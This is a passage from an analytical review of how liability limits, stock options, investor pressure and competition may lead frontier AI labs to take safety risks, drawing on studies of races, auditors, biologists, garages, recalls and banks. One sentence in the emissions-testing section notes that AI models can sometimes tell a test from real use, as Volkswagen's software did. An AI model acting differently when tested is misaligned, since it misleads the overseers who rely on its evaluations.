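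If lenders expect the gamble, however, they will lend only 55 in return for a promise of 80, so the owner bears the loss he would have imposed on them. He then has a reason to limit his own ability to gamble, for instance by accepting restrictions in the loan contract or hiring an outside auditor. Jensen and Meckling conclude that lenders who judge the owner's motives accurately do not lose on average. The patients of a hospital shut down by a cyberattack have no such protection, because they never had a contract with the lab in which they could set a price or a restriction.

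Jensen and Meckling also note that shares in an indebted company work like an option: the owners can pay off the lenders and keep the company, or leave it to the lenders. Many technology workers hold actual stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose an employee of the company in the first example has options on 1% of its shares, at a price that values the whole company at 100. If the company delays, her options are worth nothing, because she can only buy the shares for what they are already worth. If it releases, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.3, so her options are worth 0.27. She would favour release even if an accident were 90% likely, a risk at which the shareholders would prefer delay.

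She is keener on the release than most real employees would be, because her options expire straight after the decision. Options usually last for years, so an employee who expected a safer release next year would have a reason to wait. Her keenness also depends heavily on the fixed price at which she can buy shares. A colleague who joined early and can buy at a price that values the company at 10 would have 0.9 after a delay and 1.08 on average after a release. The colleague's average gain from the release is 20%, close to the shareholders' 17%, and she would oppose it if the chance of an accident were above 25%.

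### Investors who depend on a few large successes

Venture capitalists raise money from large institutions and invest it in many young companies. Most of a fund's profit comes from one or two "home runs", companies that return at least ten times the investment. The most successful funds have more failures than other funds, but their best investments also return more.

Broughman and Wansley (2023) argue in *Risk-Seeking Governance* that this leads investors to press for very risky strategies. For example, a plan might give a company worth 100 a one-in-ten chance of being worth 2,000 and otherwise ruin it. The plan is worth 200 on average, so a fund with thirty such companies would want all of them to try it, but a founder who has put her savings and working life into one of them would probably refuse.

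In Broughman and Wansley's account, founders are therefore more cautious than investors, who have to persuade them to take risks through an unwritten bargain. The founder pursues the risky strategy, and the investors let her sell some shares early, keep her in her job when the company struggles and arrange a soft landing if it fails. People outside the bargain bear some of the risk without compensation.

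Investors also buy preferred shares, which entitle them to be paid first if someone buys the company. Suppose in the first example they get the first 80 and split the rest equally with the founder. Delay leaves her with 10, while release gives her a 90% chance of 25. The table compares everyone's position, assuming nobody minds risk for its own sake.

| | Value if the company delays | Expected value if it releases | Prefers delay if the accident risk is above |
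|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including outsiders | 100 | 30 | 3% |
| All shareholders together | 100 | 117 | 23% |
| Investors with preferred shares | 90 | 94.5 | 14% |
| Founder alongside those investors | 10 | 22.5 | 60% |
| Employee with options priced at 100 | 0 | 0.27 | No level below 100% |
| Employee with options priced at 10 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 25% |

Preferred shares make the founder favour the release more and the investors favour it less. The investors' appetite for risk must therefore come from the rest of their portfolio and the hope of a much larger success than this release could bring.

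Broughman and Wansley mention the scandals at Uber, WeWork and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, where investors could not or would not restrain the founders. This is weaker evidence than if investors had asked for the risks. Their theory also fits some frontier labs better than others. Google DeepMind gets its money from its parent company, not from venture capital funds. A lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars is already the huge success that a venture capital fund hopes for, and an early investor who hasn't yet sold may have most of the fund's profit at stake in that one company.

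### Work that employers can measure

Pay can also unintentionally shift employees' effort away from safety. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employee who divides her attention between two tasks, only one of which her employer can measure. She is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and to divide it however the employer asks. But if she earns a bonus for the measured task, every hour she spends on the other task reduces her bonus, so she stops doing that task. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage and no bonus.

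They use this to explain why few home renovation contracts reward builders for finishing on time, even though delays are common, a nuisance and easy to prove. They argue that the homeowner also wants care and attention to detail, which the builder would sacrifice to meet the deadline.

A lab can measure a model launch by its date, sales and benchmark scores, but a prevented accident leaves no record. A lab that pays its staff for launches should therefore expect them to neglect accident prevention. Holmström and Milgrom's analysis suggests assigning the two kinds of work to different people, with stronger incentives for those whose work the employer can measure. A safety team would then receive a flat salary, and the lab could also require the team's approval for every launch. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work expanded from pay to include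 such non-financial instruments.

This advice is for an employer who wants the unmeasured work done. Shareholders who would pay only 13 for a test that prevents 100 of harm have little reason to fix a bonus scheme that doesn't reward it.

The theory also assumes that the two tasks compete for the same attention, but sometimes one makes the other easier. A researcher who learns how to control a model's behaviour may make it both safer and more useful, and Holmström and Milgrom find a stronger case for rewarding measurable work when the tasks help each other. Shares are a broader reward than a launch bonus, because their price falls if a launch damages the company's reputation. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, people who own the asset they work with may be too careful with it, and need strong rewards for output to balance this.

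### Work that future employers can see

Staff also think about their next job. In Holmström (1999), *Managerial Incentive Problems*, nobody knows exactly how talented a manager is, so employers judge managers by their results and pay them accordingly. Effort improves results, so managers have a reason to work hard even on a fixed salary. This incentive is strongest early in a career, when employers know least about a manager's talent. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects errors in this part of the mathematics, but the results remain qualitatively the same.

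Researchers don't build a public reputation through work that nobody outside the company can see. A young researcher therefore has a reason to prefer building a famous model to preventing an accident. She can also build a reputation by publishing safety research, so this incentive discourages safety work only when outsiders can't see it.

Holmström finds that career concerns often make managers too cautious. Suppose employers think a manager has a 50% chance of being talented, and that a talented manager's projects succeed 80% of the time and an untalented one's 40%. After a success, employers raise their estimate to 67%, and after a failure they lower it to 25%. Weighted by the probability of each result, the new estimates average 50%, the same as before the project. If the manager's salary is proportional to this estimate, a project makes his pay uncertain without raising it on average,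 so if he dislikes risk he will claim that he found nothing worth doing. Holmström suggests stock options as a possible remedy, because they let a manager share in success without sharing in failure. Stock options that seem to encourage recklessness when considered alone may therefore be offsetting too much caution.

The result changes if employers pay stars disproportionately well. If only people with an estimate above 60% can get the best-paid jobs, the manager whose estimate is 50% needs a success to get one and loses little by failing. A manager whom employers underrate also has a reason to gamble, because he expects to do better than they think.

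In Holmström's model, a manager can protect his reputation by doing nothing. That may not work at a lab where everyone expects a new model every few months, because colleagues and future employers would notice a delay. A launch can also look like a success for years before it harms anyone, and by then the manager may have changed jobs.

### What a valuable company has to lose

All these reasons to take risks weaken if the company has a profitable future to protect. Economists call the value of that future the company's franchise value, and have studied its effect on risk mostly in banks. Similarly, injurers in Shavell's model take more care when they have more assets to lose.

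Suppose that release still adds 30 and carries a 10% risk of causing 1,000 of harm, but the company starts with more than 100. Once the company is worth more than 270, its shareholders prefer delay, because a 10% chance of losing its whole value outweighs a 90% chance of gaining 30. They reach that point long before the company could pay for all the harm. If the company is worth 1,000, its shareholders would lose about 70 on average from release, the same as the average loss to society as a whole.

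But a larger company may have more to gain from each release. If a release adds 30% to the company's value instead of a fixed 30, shareholders prefer release no matter how much the company is worth. Investors value frontier labs mainly for what future models may earn, so the gain from the next model could easily grow with the company.

Franchise value also protects outsiders only to the extent that the company expects to suffer for harming them. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who cannot pay from injurers who are never identified. A company worth 1,000 can pay for the accident in the example, but its shareholders will again prefer release if the company expects victims to trace fewer than three in ten such accidents to it.

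The case for release in the original example also depends on a delay permanently costing the company 30. If the company could make the model safe within a year and then earn nearly as much from it, waiting might leave the company worth 120 today. The shareholders would then prefer to wait, since release now is worth only 117. A company without rivals can often wait, but one with rivals may not, partly for fear of losing the market.

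Employees may want caution for more personal reasons. Many people with nearly all their savings in the company's shares would refuse a bet that offered a 30% gain but carried a one-in-ten chance of losing almost everything. Jensen and Meckling add that managers who earn more than they could elsewhere, or who have skills that only their present company needs, may avoid a risk of bankruptcy that shareholders would accept. AI researchers probably have little fear of unemployment, because several labs want to hire them. Employees' fear of losing the value of their unsold shares could be strong, but it should fade as they sell.

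Large investors often own many other assets that a disaster would damage. In the example, the victims' expected loss after compensation is 87. If the shareholders also owned a fifth of whatever the accident destroyed, they would bear about 17.4 of this loss, slightly more than the 17 they gain from release, so they would prefer delay. This reasoning could apply to a fund that holds shares in most large companies, or to Google and Amazon, which own parts of Anthropic and also run computer systems that thousands of businesses depend on. It applies less well to deaths, or to harm in countries where the investor owns nothing. Some investors also hold shares in chip makers and data centres, which gain from faster AI development.

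Concern for reputation discourages failures that customers can see, but it protects strangers less well. Jensen and Meckling observe that people who buy a computer care whether its maker will survive, since they need repairs and new software for years. Similarly, a bank that builds its services on a lab's model has reason to care whether the lab survives. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects that an AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, the 1979 US nuclear accident, would damage the whole industry's reputation. The lab responsible would then bear only part of the commercial damage, and a careful lab could suffer for another lab's mistake.

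Even strong incentives for caution work only if managers recognize the danger. Trout lists overconfidence among the problems of a young industry full of optimistic founders. A founder who put the chance of an accident at 1% would calculate that release was better for everyone (120 against 100). If the true chance were 10%, the founder would make the same mistake as the selfish shareholder without feeling any conflict of interest.

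### Facts that would tell the two sides apart

One can start assessing the effect of limited liability by comparing the largest harm a release could plausibly do with what the lab could pay after an accident, including through insurance. If the lab could pay in full and victims could prove their case, limited liability would explain little of its behaviour.

Employees' pay can also reward risk, if they hold options with an exercise price near the current share value, or care, if their shares are locked up for years. If having most of their wealth in the company makes staff cautious, they should become more willing to take risks after a chance to sell. If options are the main influence, employees with recent options and high exercise prices should be keener on a launch than colleagues who joined early. Testing either idea would require data on what individuals held and what they argued for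 at the time, because a lab's overall policy wouldn't show the differences between them.

Promotions would show whether a lab rewards launching models more than preventing harm. Researchers could compare how quickly the lab promoted people who delayed a model for safety reasons and people who shipped on time. They could also check what happened to managers whose launches later caused harm.

Researchers could also follow a single lab as its finances change. If the franchise-value argument is right, the lab should test its models more as the company becomes more valuable, at least while the stakes of each launch stay the same. If risk-shifting occurs, the lab should test less when money is short and the shareholders have little left to lose. An increase in testing as valuations rise is hard to interpret at frontier labs, because their models became more capable over the same period, and a lab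 might test more only because a more capable model has more problems to find.

The kinds of harm a lab spends money to prevent may reveal more about its motives. A lab that cares mainly about its own value should work hardest on failures that customers would notice or victims could trace to it, such as leaked data, and neglect harm that nobody could connect to it. If it also spends heavily on preventing untraceable harm to strangers when no law requires it, its managers probably care about more than the share price.

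## Experiments on racing and on judgement under a financial interest

The race models assume that people work out which choice benefits them most and then make it. Experiments can test this, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and watches what people do. They can also test whether a financial interest changes what people sincerely believe, which the models leave out.

### A race for a £2 prize

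For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After time-outs, failed comprehension tests and other losses, 340 completed the experiment. Their average age was about 28, and 44% of those in the main analysis were South African. They played in pairs, each acting as a company in a technological race. They read that the winner would gain "technological supremacy", but the instructions did not mention AI.

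In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points that round, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players did not know when it would end. Whoever had moved furthest by the end won 100 points, worth £2, or half of that in a tie. Players received £2 for taking part and a bonus of up to £5.

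Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

The paper's formulas give these average earnings, in points, for a player who makes the same choice in every round:

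| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At the two higher levels of risk, both players do much better if both play Safe. But as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a tiny lead wins the whole prize, so a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race, that choice carries only a 10% risk, even when the maximum risk is 90%.

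Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and neither came true. They expected people to choose Safe more often with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, but from the second round on, both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected players' attitudes to risk to affect their choices. To measure those attitudes, they had each volunteer pick one of six coin-flip gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice of gamble did not predict how often people chose Unsafe, though a single choice is a rough measure of attitude to risk and may have missed a small effect.

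The researchers added the group with a 10% maximum later, after seeing that people were not playing as their original model predicted. That group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than the other two groups, so people did respond to risk, but only when the difference was very large.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's next move. In a regression controlling for the player's own last move and position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%. Players who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

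The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed regression, being one step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. This estimate applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and it barely reaches statistical significance (p = 0.048). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely than those behind to choose it again. In a second regression, which allows some pairs to be more inclined to Unsafe throughout, the effects of the rival's move and of position fall just short of significance. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

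They attribute the pattern to a fear of falling behind, but the rules could explain it more simply. A player who finishes second faces no setback, so someone well behind can choose Unsafe for its higher pay and risk a setback only if they catch up. Shareholders in a nearly bankrupt company are in a similar position, with little left to lose from a gamble.

### The model of imitation

Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread because players copy them. It has four strategies:

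- always choose Safe
- always choose Unsafe
- start with Safe, then copy the rival's last move
- start with Unsafe, then copy the rival's last move.

In a simulated population, a player whose average earnings are f(B) compares them with another player's average earnings, f(A), and adopts that player's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(f(A) − f(B)))). β sets how strongly the difference in earnings affects this probability. Players also occasionally switch strategy at random.

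When earnings matter a great deal (β = 2), the most common strategy is to always choose Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, to start Unsafe and then copy the rival at 60%, and to start Safe and then copy at 90%. Starting Safe and then copying does well because a player who stays half a step behind an Unsafe rival never faces the setback. Always choosing Safe does badly at every risk level, since a rival can beat it with one Unsafe move at the start.

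With β that high, the model predicts almost no Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90%, yet the volunteers chose Unsafe more than half the time. The best-fitting version has a β of only 0.01. At that value, a player who sees another strategy earning 50 points more copies it 62% of the time, instead of almost always. The model therefore matches the volunteers largely because its players behave almost randomly. It also has no strategy that depends on a player's position, so it can't be used to test the claim about falling behind.

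### Other race games

Experiments on patent races, in which players choose how much to invest in finishing first and safety plays no part, suggest that falling behind can also discourage people. In Kassab and Xie (2025), *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players tried hardest when they were level with their rival and least when they were behind. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Zizzo found no difference in investment between leaders and followers who were not far behind. A lab that has fallen well behind might therefore give up instead of cutting corners, particularly if catching up costs billions of dollars, whereas players in Fernández Domingos and Han's game paid nothing until they had caught up.

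In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game in races of two to five players. Adding rivals had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. Some of the models could recite the rules but lost track of the race, so they are a poor substitute for human players.

Fernández Domingos and Han leave commitments, monitoring and liability to future experiments. In the theoretical literature, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020) finds that penalties can slow down unsafe developers but can also hold back innovation through over-regulation. The developers in that study were simulated, though, and real people may respond differently to a fine or a promise.

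Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build advanced AI, provides some evidence on how people use promises. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and divide up their research effort, and they can keep either secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Four were for groups from AI companies, and at least 39 included players with expert knowledge of the field.

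The companies generally ended up racing, and they often neglected safety internally while stressing it to governments. Teams could agree to slow down, but they found it hard to trust one another and often cheated. In one example, a team playing Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI until the necessary safety research is complete, then carries on in secret. Hidden cheating of this kind makes pacing hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The companies also almost always raced when all research was public, which counts somewhat against Gan's suggestion that immediate publication would slow labs down.

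These are the recollections of three facilitators who helped to design the game and decided the outcome of many moves. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, so the rules partly explain how often races occurred. The deception is more informative, because the players chose it themselves. But a player who lies to another team faces no consequences after the game, whereas a company that breaks a treaty could face prosecution and lose its customers' trust.

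### Honest judgement with an interest in the answer

A player who chooses Unsafe in a race game knows that it is the riskier option, but a lab employee who approves a release may sincerely think it is safe. Psychologists and economists have studied whether people's sincere judgements can still be biased towards their own interests or their employer's.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms five cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company in question had hired them, and the other half read that they worked for an outside investor who was thinking of buying into it. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

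The difference is statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from almost nothing to about 15 percentage points. When the auditors gave their own view of the correct figures, those working for the company were more generous to it, though this difference could be due to chance. Several features of the study should have made the auditors careful. They had recently left Arthur Andersen, which closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias". The cases were also hypothetical, so approving the accounts earned them nothing. More experienced auditors gave much the same answers as the rest. Having auditors work out the right figures before they saw the company's did not reduce the bias.

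A second experiment tested whether people believe their own slanted judgements. Moore and colleagues put 112 volunteers into groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of a company, each with their own agent to advise them on the price. The agents had a reason to favour their own side in public. They then gave a private estimate that only the experimenters would see. A panel of professors had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was within $3 million of that figure.

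The agents' private estimates leaned the same way as their public ones, even though an agent who was only exaggerating for a client could have dropped the exaggeration to earn the $3. Moore and colleagues conclude that the agents believed what they had said. A larger reward might have made them think harder, but they had nothing to gain from a biased private estimate.

Negotiators show a similar bias about what is fair. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments, some of which randomly assigned people to be the plaintiff or defendant in a lawsuit. People's views of a fair settlement favoured their own side because they weighed the evidence selectively, and this bias made them less likely to reach an agreement. It also appeared in real pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

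The bias seems to be more than a bargaining tactic, because people kept it even when it cost them money. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) describes experiments in which a failure to agree led to a strike that cost both sides money, and the more biased the negotiators were, the longer the strikes lasted. However, Babcock and Loewenstein report that the bias can be corrected, and that correcting it makes deadlock less common.

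Suppose a tester at a frontier lab finds that a new model can complete part of a dangerous task, such as planning a cyberattack. She has to judge whether this would seriously help a criminal, and no rule settles the question. If she owns shares in the lab and her colleagues are waiting to launch, she may find the reassuring interpretation more convincing and report it in good faith. The shares could have influenced her judgement even if she was sincere. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

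The same bias could affect a safety researcher whose grants depend on finding dangers. It also makes it harder to separate two usual explanations for haste, financial incentives and sincere belief, since a founder may believe his lab must move fast partly because he stands to gain. Bias can have the most influence when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in the auditors' cases. A lab could limit that influence by deciding before a test exactly which result would stop a release.

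### How far the results carry over to labs

In all these experiments the researchers supply the incentive, so the results can't show whether labs have one. The experiments are more useful for the second step, whether an incentive changes a decision, because researchers can give the incentive to some people and not to others. Moore and colleagues did this by varying who had hired the auditors, but Fernández Domingos and Han gave every player a rival. The unsafe option also paid more in each round, so people might have chosen it just as often if they had been developing the technology alone. Their experiment therefore shows how people behave during a race, but not how much of the risk-taking the race caused.

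The race experiment doesn't test the third step, whether the decision moved a cost onto outsiders. A setback took money only from the player who had chosen Unsafe, and even the losing rival kept their earnings. A version in which the setback took money from a bystander would come closer, but it isn't obvious what people would do. Some might be more careful with a stranger's money than with their own, and others less.

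Nobody knows whether people who play for £2 would behave the same way if they were playing for a very large sum. A larger prize is more tempting, but it also gives people more reason to think carefully. Most people who decide on a release also know far more about the risks than a volunteer who has read four pages of instructions, and they rarely decide alone. Colleagues, lawyers and directors can catch one person's biased judgement, though a reviewer who also owns shares in the company may well make the same mistake.

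## Evidence from science, banking, aviation and product safety

Researchers have measured how some scientists, garage owners and bankers respond to rivals, bonuses and falling profits. These people have far more at stake than volunteers in an experiment. The results apply to AI labs only to the extent that the same pressures would work the same way there.

### Scientists who race to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets more credit than the second. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, keeping only the first structure for each protein. The archive scores every structure on the precision of the data and on how well the model fits them, which provides an objective measure of quality.

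Hill and Stein used facts that scientists knew at the outset, such as the species and the number of earlier papers on the protein, to predict how often others would cite each result. They compared promising projects (at the 90th percentile of predicted citations) with unpromising ones (at the 10th). Two teams were about 60% more likely to race for a promising protein than for an unpromising one (roughly 10% against 6%). Scientists also finished the promising projects about two and a half months sooner, out of a typical 22 months, and their structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality, enough to move an average structure down to about the bottom quarter.

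Promising proteins might be harder to work on, but controlling for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the estimated loss of quality by only a tenth. A stronger check uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less reason to fear that someone else will publish first.

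These groups spent slightly longer on promising proteins, while other scientists spent less time on them. As a protein's promise rose, the quality of the groups' work fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the quality of other scientists' work fell by 0.4 standard deviations more. Hill and Stein attribute this extra drop, and a time saving of just over four months, to competition. They consider the estimate conservative because the groups may also care a little about coming first. The estimate assumes that any hidden difficulty in working on promising proteins affects both kinds of team equally.

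However, structures that more than one team turned out to be working on were only 0.02 standard deviations worse than the rest, a difference that could be chance. Hill and Stein explain that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and usually can't see who else is working on a protein. The same may be true of AI labs.

Hill and Stein tested the effect of fear of a rival directly by asking 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those told that a rival was probably working on the same thing expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told they were probably alone. Their planned quality checks fell by much less, about 3% overall and 5 to 10% for repeating the main experiment or running extra ones. A larger survey of 8,237 scientists found broadly similar responses in other fields. These are answers to a hypothetical question, and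 fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied. But they suggest that a team can work much faster while cutting few checks, so a short gap between a lab's releases is weak evidence that it skipped tests.

Biologists who win these races gain only a modest reward. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that a losing team is only 2.6% less likely to publish, although its work gets less attention. Armstrong and colleagues' model of AI races assumes that the winner takes everything, but the biologists seem to have rushed for much less. AI labs might therefore cut corners for a seven-week lead, even if that lead would not be decisive.

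Other teams later made up most of the quality lost to haste, but improving a structure usually means running a new experiment from the beginning, at a cost of about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion on such repairs since 1971. They also report that about 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories are too coarse for designing drugs, by one common standard. The study therefore provides evidence for all three steps of the critics' charge.

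Hill and Stein expect the same pattern in fields where researchers agree on which projects are valuable, lose something by coming second, and improve their work through steady effort. The first two conditions seem to hold for frontier labs. The third holds for some safety work, such as a long series of tests, but not for research that depends on an unpredictable breakthrough. Labs also have no equivalent of the archive's quality scores. If outsiders can't see how safe a model is, a lab has less to lose by neglecting safety than a biologist does by depositing a poor structure.

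### Garages that let dirty cars pass

New York State requires regular emissions tests, which licensed private garages carry out at a fixed price. A garage that fails a car can lose a customer who would have paid for years of repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose cars had failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

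The study covered 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010, and counted each garage's competitors within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. It compared cars of the same make, model, age and mileage in the same broad area. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, each additional competitor led a garage to pass roughly one more in every hundred cars that should have failed.

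The effect varied a great deal between garages and between cars:

| Tests | Change in pass rate for each extra competitor (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Garages open for more than a year | +0.07 |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 |
| Cars from model years 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from model year 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Luxury cars | about 0 |

The best evidence of cheating is that competition affected the test results of older cars but had no measurable effect on those of newer cars. The test reads faults from the car's own computer. A mechanic can erase them beforehand, but the computer then shows some of its self-checks as unfinished. The rules allowed two unfinished checks on a car from 2000 or earlier but only one on a newer car, which made this kind of cheating harder on newer cars. Making a test harder to fake may therefore do more good than reducing the number of competitors.

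New garages responded most strongly and were also most at risk, since 40% closed within a year. Luxury-car owners rarely switched garages, so garages had less to gain by pleasing them.

Bennett and colleagues also looked at garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates fell by about 0.8 points for each nearby garage, although neighbours should have made no difference. Areas with many garages may differ in ways that the comparison doesn't capture.

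Competition probably explains only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies, mostly of an older tailpipe test, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. The effect of each extra competitor, one in a hundred, is small by comparison, even though the first competitor has about three times the average effect. A garage with no rival nearby still has a reason to cheat, because it wants its customers to come back.

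The customers were happy with the service, but it harmed people who breathe the air. Reputation does not prevent this kind of harm. A lab would be in a similar position if its customers preferred a model that refused fewer requests and some of the additional requests it accepted endangered other people.

The companies that audit AI labs may be the closest parallel to the garages. The White House accord provides for external auditors. If a lab chooses and pays its auditor, and can switch after a bad report, the auditor will have the same reason to be lenient as the garages. New auditors without an established business may be the most lenient. However, the garages handled thousands of routine tests that few people would examine, while an auditor of a frontier lab would have a handful of clients and get much more publicity.

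Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that compared carmakers' on-road emissions with the legal standards. It linked fiercer competition, measured by market share and the number of similar cars on sale, to more cheating. Volkswagen had installed software that detected when a car was being tested and changed how the car ran. AI models can also sometimes distinguish a test from real use, even without being designed to, so a lab's own test results could mislead it.

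### Stock options and product recalls

*Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) used product recalls to test whether stock options encourage chief executives to take risks. According to an account from the researchers' university (Gilroy, 2015), they followed 386 chief executives from 2004 to 2011, all at companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They measured the share of each executive's pay that came from options over two years, then looked for recalls in the following year.

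Companies that paid their chief executives more in options were more likely to have a recall and had more of them. Raising options from 25% to 75% of pay increased the probability of a recall by 35%, according to a news report quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016). If the probability started at 10%, this very large change in pay would raise it to 13.5%, a noticeable increase.

The executives did not receive their options at random. A board that wants a bold strategy may choose both a bold executive and option-heavy pay, and then the options would explain less. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a careless company may never discover its faulty products or may not report them. The FDA's supervision reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Counts of incidents disclosed by AI labs would be much harder to interpret, because a lab that looks hard for problems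 and reports them would appear worse than one that does neither.

The link was weaker for long-serving executives and almost absent for founders. Wowak suggests that founders care more about protecting their companies than about a large payout. This matters for frontier labs because founders still lead OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Options may have more influence on the managers below them, whom the study did not cover.

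### Whether bankers' pay explains the crash

The investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. Their executives lost fortunes, and each chief executive's shares fell by more than $900 million in value from their peak in early 2007. Many people concluded from these losses that pay could not have caused the banks' risk-taking.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, used the executives' official filings to calculate what they had already taken out. Between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at each bank received the following, in 2009 dollars:

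| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | over $300 million | over $150 million |
| Sales of shares and options | about $1.1 billion | about $850 million |
| Value of holdings at the start of 2000 | about $800 million | about $600 million |

Both teams therefore came out well ahead of where they started, while shareholders who held on throughout lost most of their investment. The executives kept all their bonuses, even though the profits behind them later disappeared. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that this gave the executives a reason to raise short-term results even if doing so made a large loss more likely later. They do not claim that this incentive caused the collapse. The executives kept many of their shares to the end, so they evidently did not expect the collapse.

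Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, compared chief executives at many American banks. Banks whose chief executives had interests closer to those of shareholders did no better in the crisis, and there was some evidence that they did worse. They should have done better if badly designed pay had caused the losses. Option-heavy pay did not predict worse results either. The chief executives had not sold their shares ahead of the crisis, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that they probably took risks they thought were good for shareholders.

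These findings can both be true. Bebchuk and colleagues show that executives at two failed banks could profit from risks that eventually ruined their companies, but they did not compare these banks with ones that survived. Fahlenbrach and Stulz make that comparison, so theirs is the better evidence on whether differences in pay mattered. It is weaker evidence on the effect of a form of pay that nearly all banks shared. It also doesn't rule out shareholders' incentives as a cause of the risk-taking. If limited liability makes risk attractive to shareholders, an executive whose interests match theirs should take more risk.

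To judge whether owning shares encourages staff at an AI lab to take risks, one would need to know how many they can sell before the consequences of a launch become clear. A bank's losses eventually appear in its accounts. But if a model helps someone commit a crime, the lab's accounts may never show the harm, so even an employee who holds her shares for ten years might not lose money from her mistake.

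### Profits, competition and going public

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested the franchise-value argument on large American banks in the 1970s and 1980s, when states were relaxing the rules that had protected banks from competition. Keeley measured a bank's market power by comparing the market value of its assets with their value in its accounts. Banks with more market power kept more capital to absorb losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them safer.

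Keeley argues that competition reduced the value of banks' future profits and so encouraged them to gamble. Causation may also run partly the other way, since investors will pay more for a bank they consider well run. Government insurance also made gambling cheaper for banks, because insured depositors had no reason to demand higher interest from a risky one. AI labs have no deposit insurance, but they may have a similar advantage if they don't expect to pay for the harm they do to strangers. Keeley's result would then suggest that a lab becomes more dangerous as rivals reduce its expected profits, even if it never races them.

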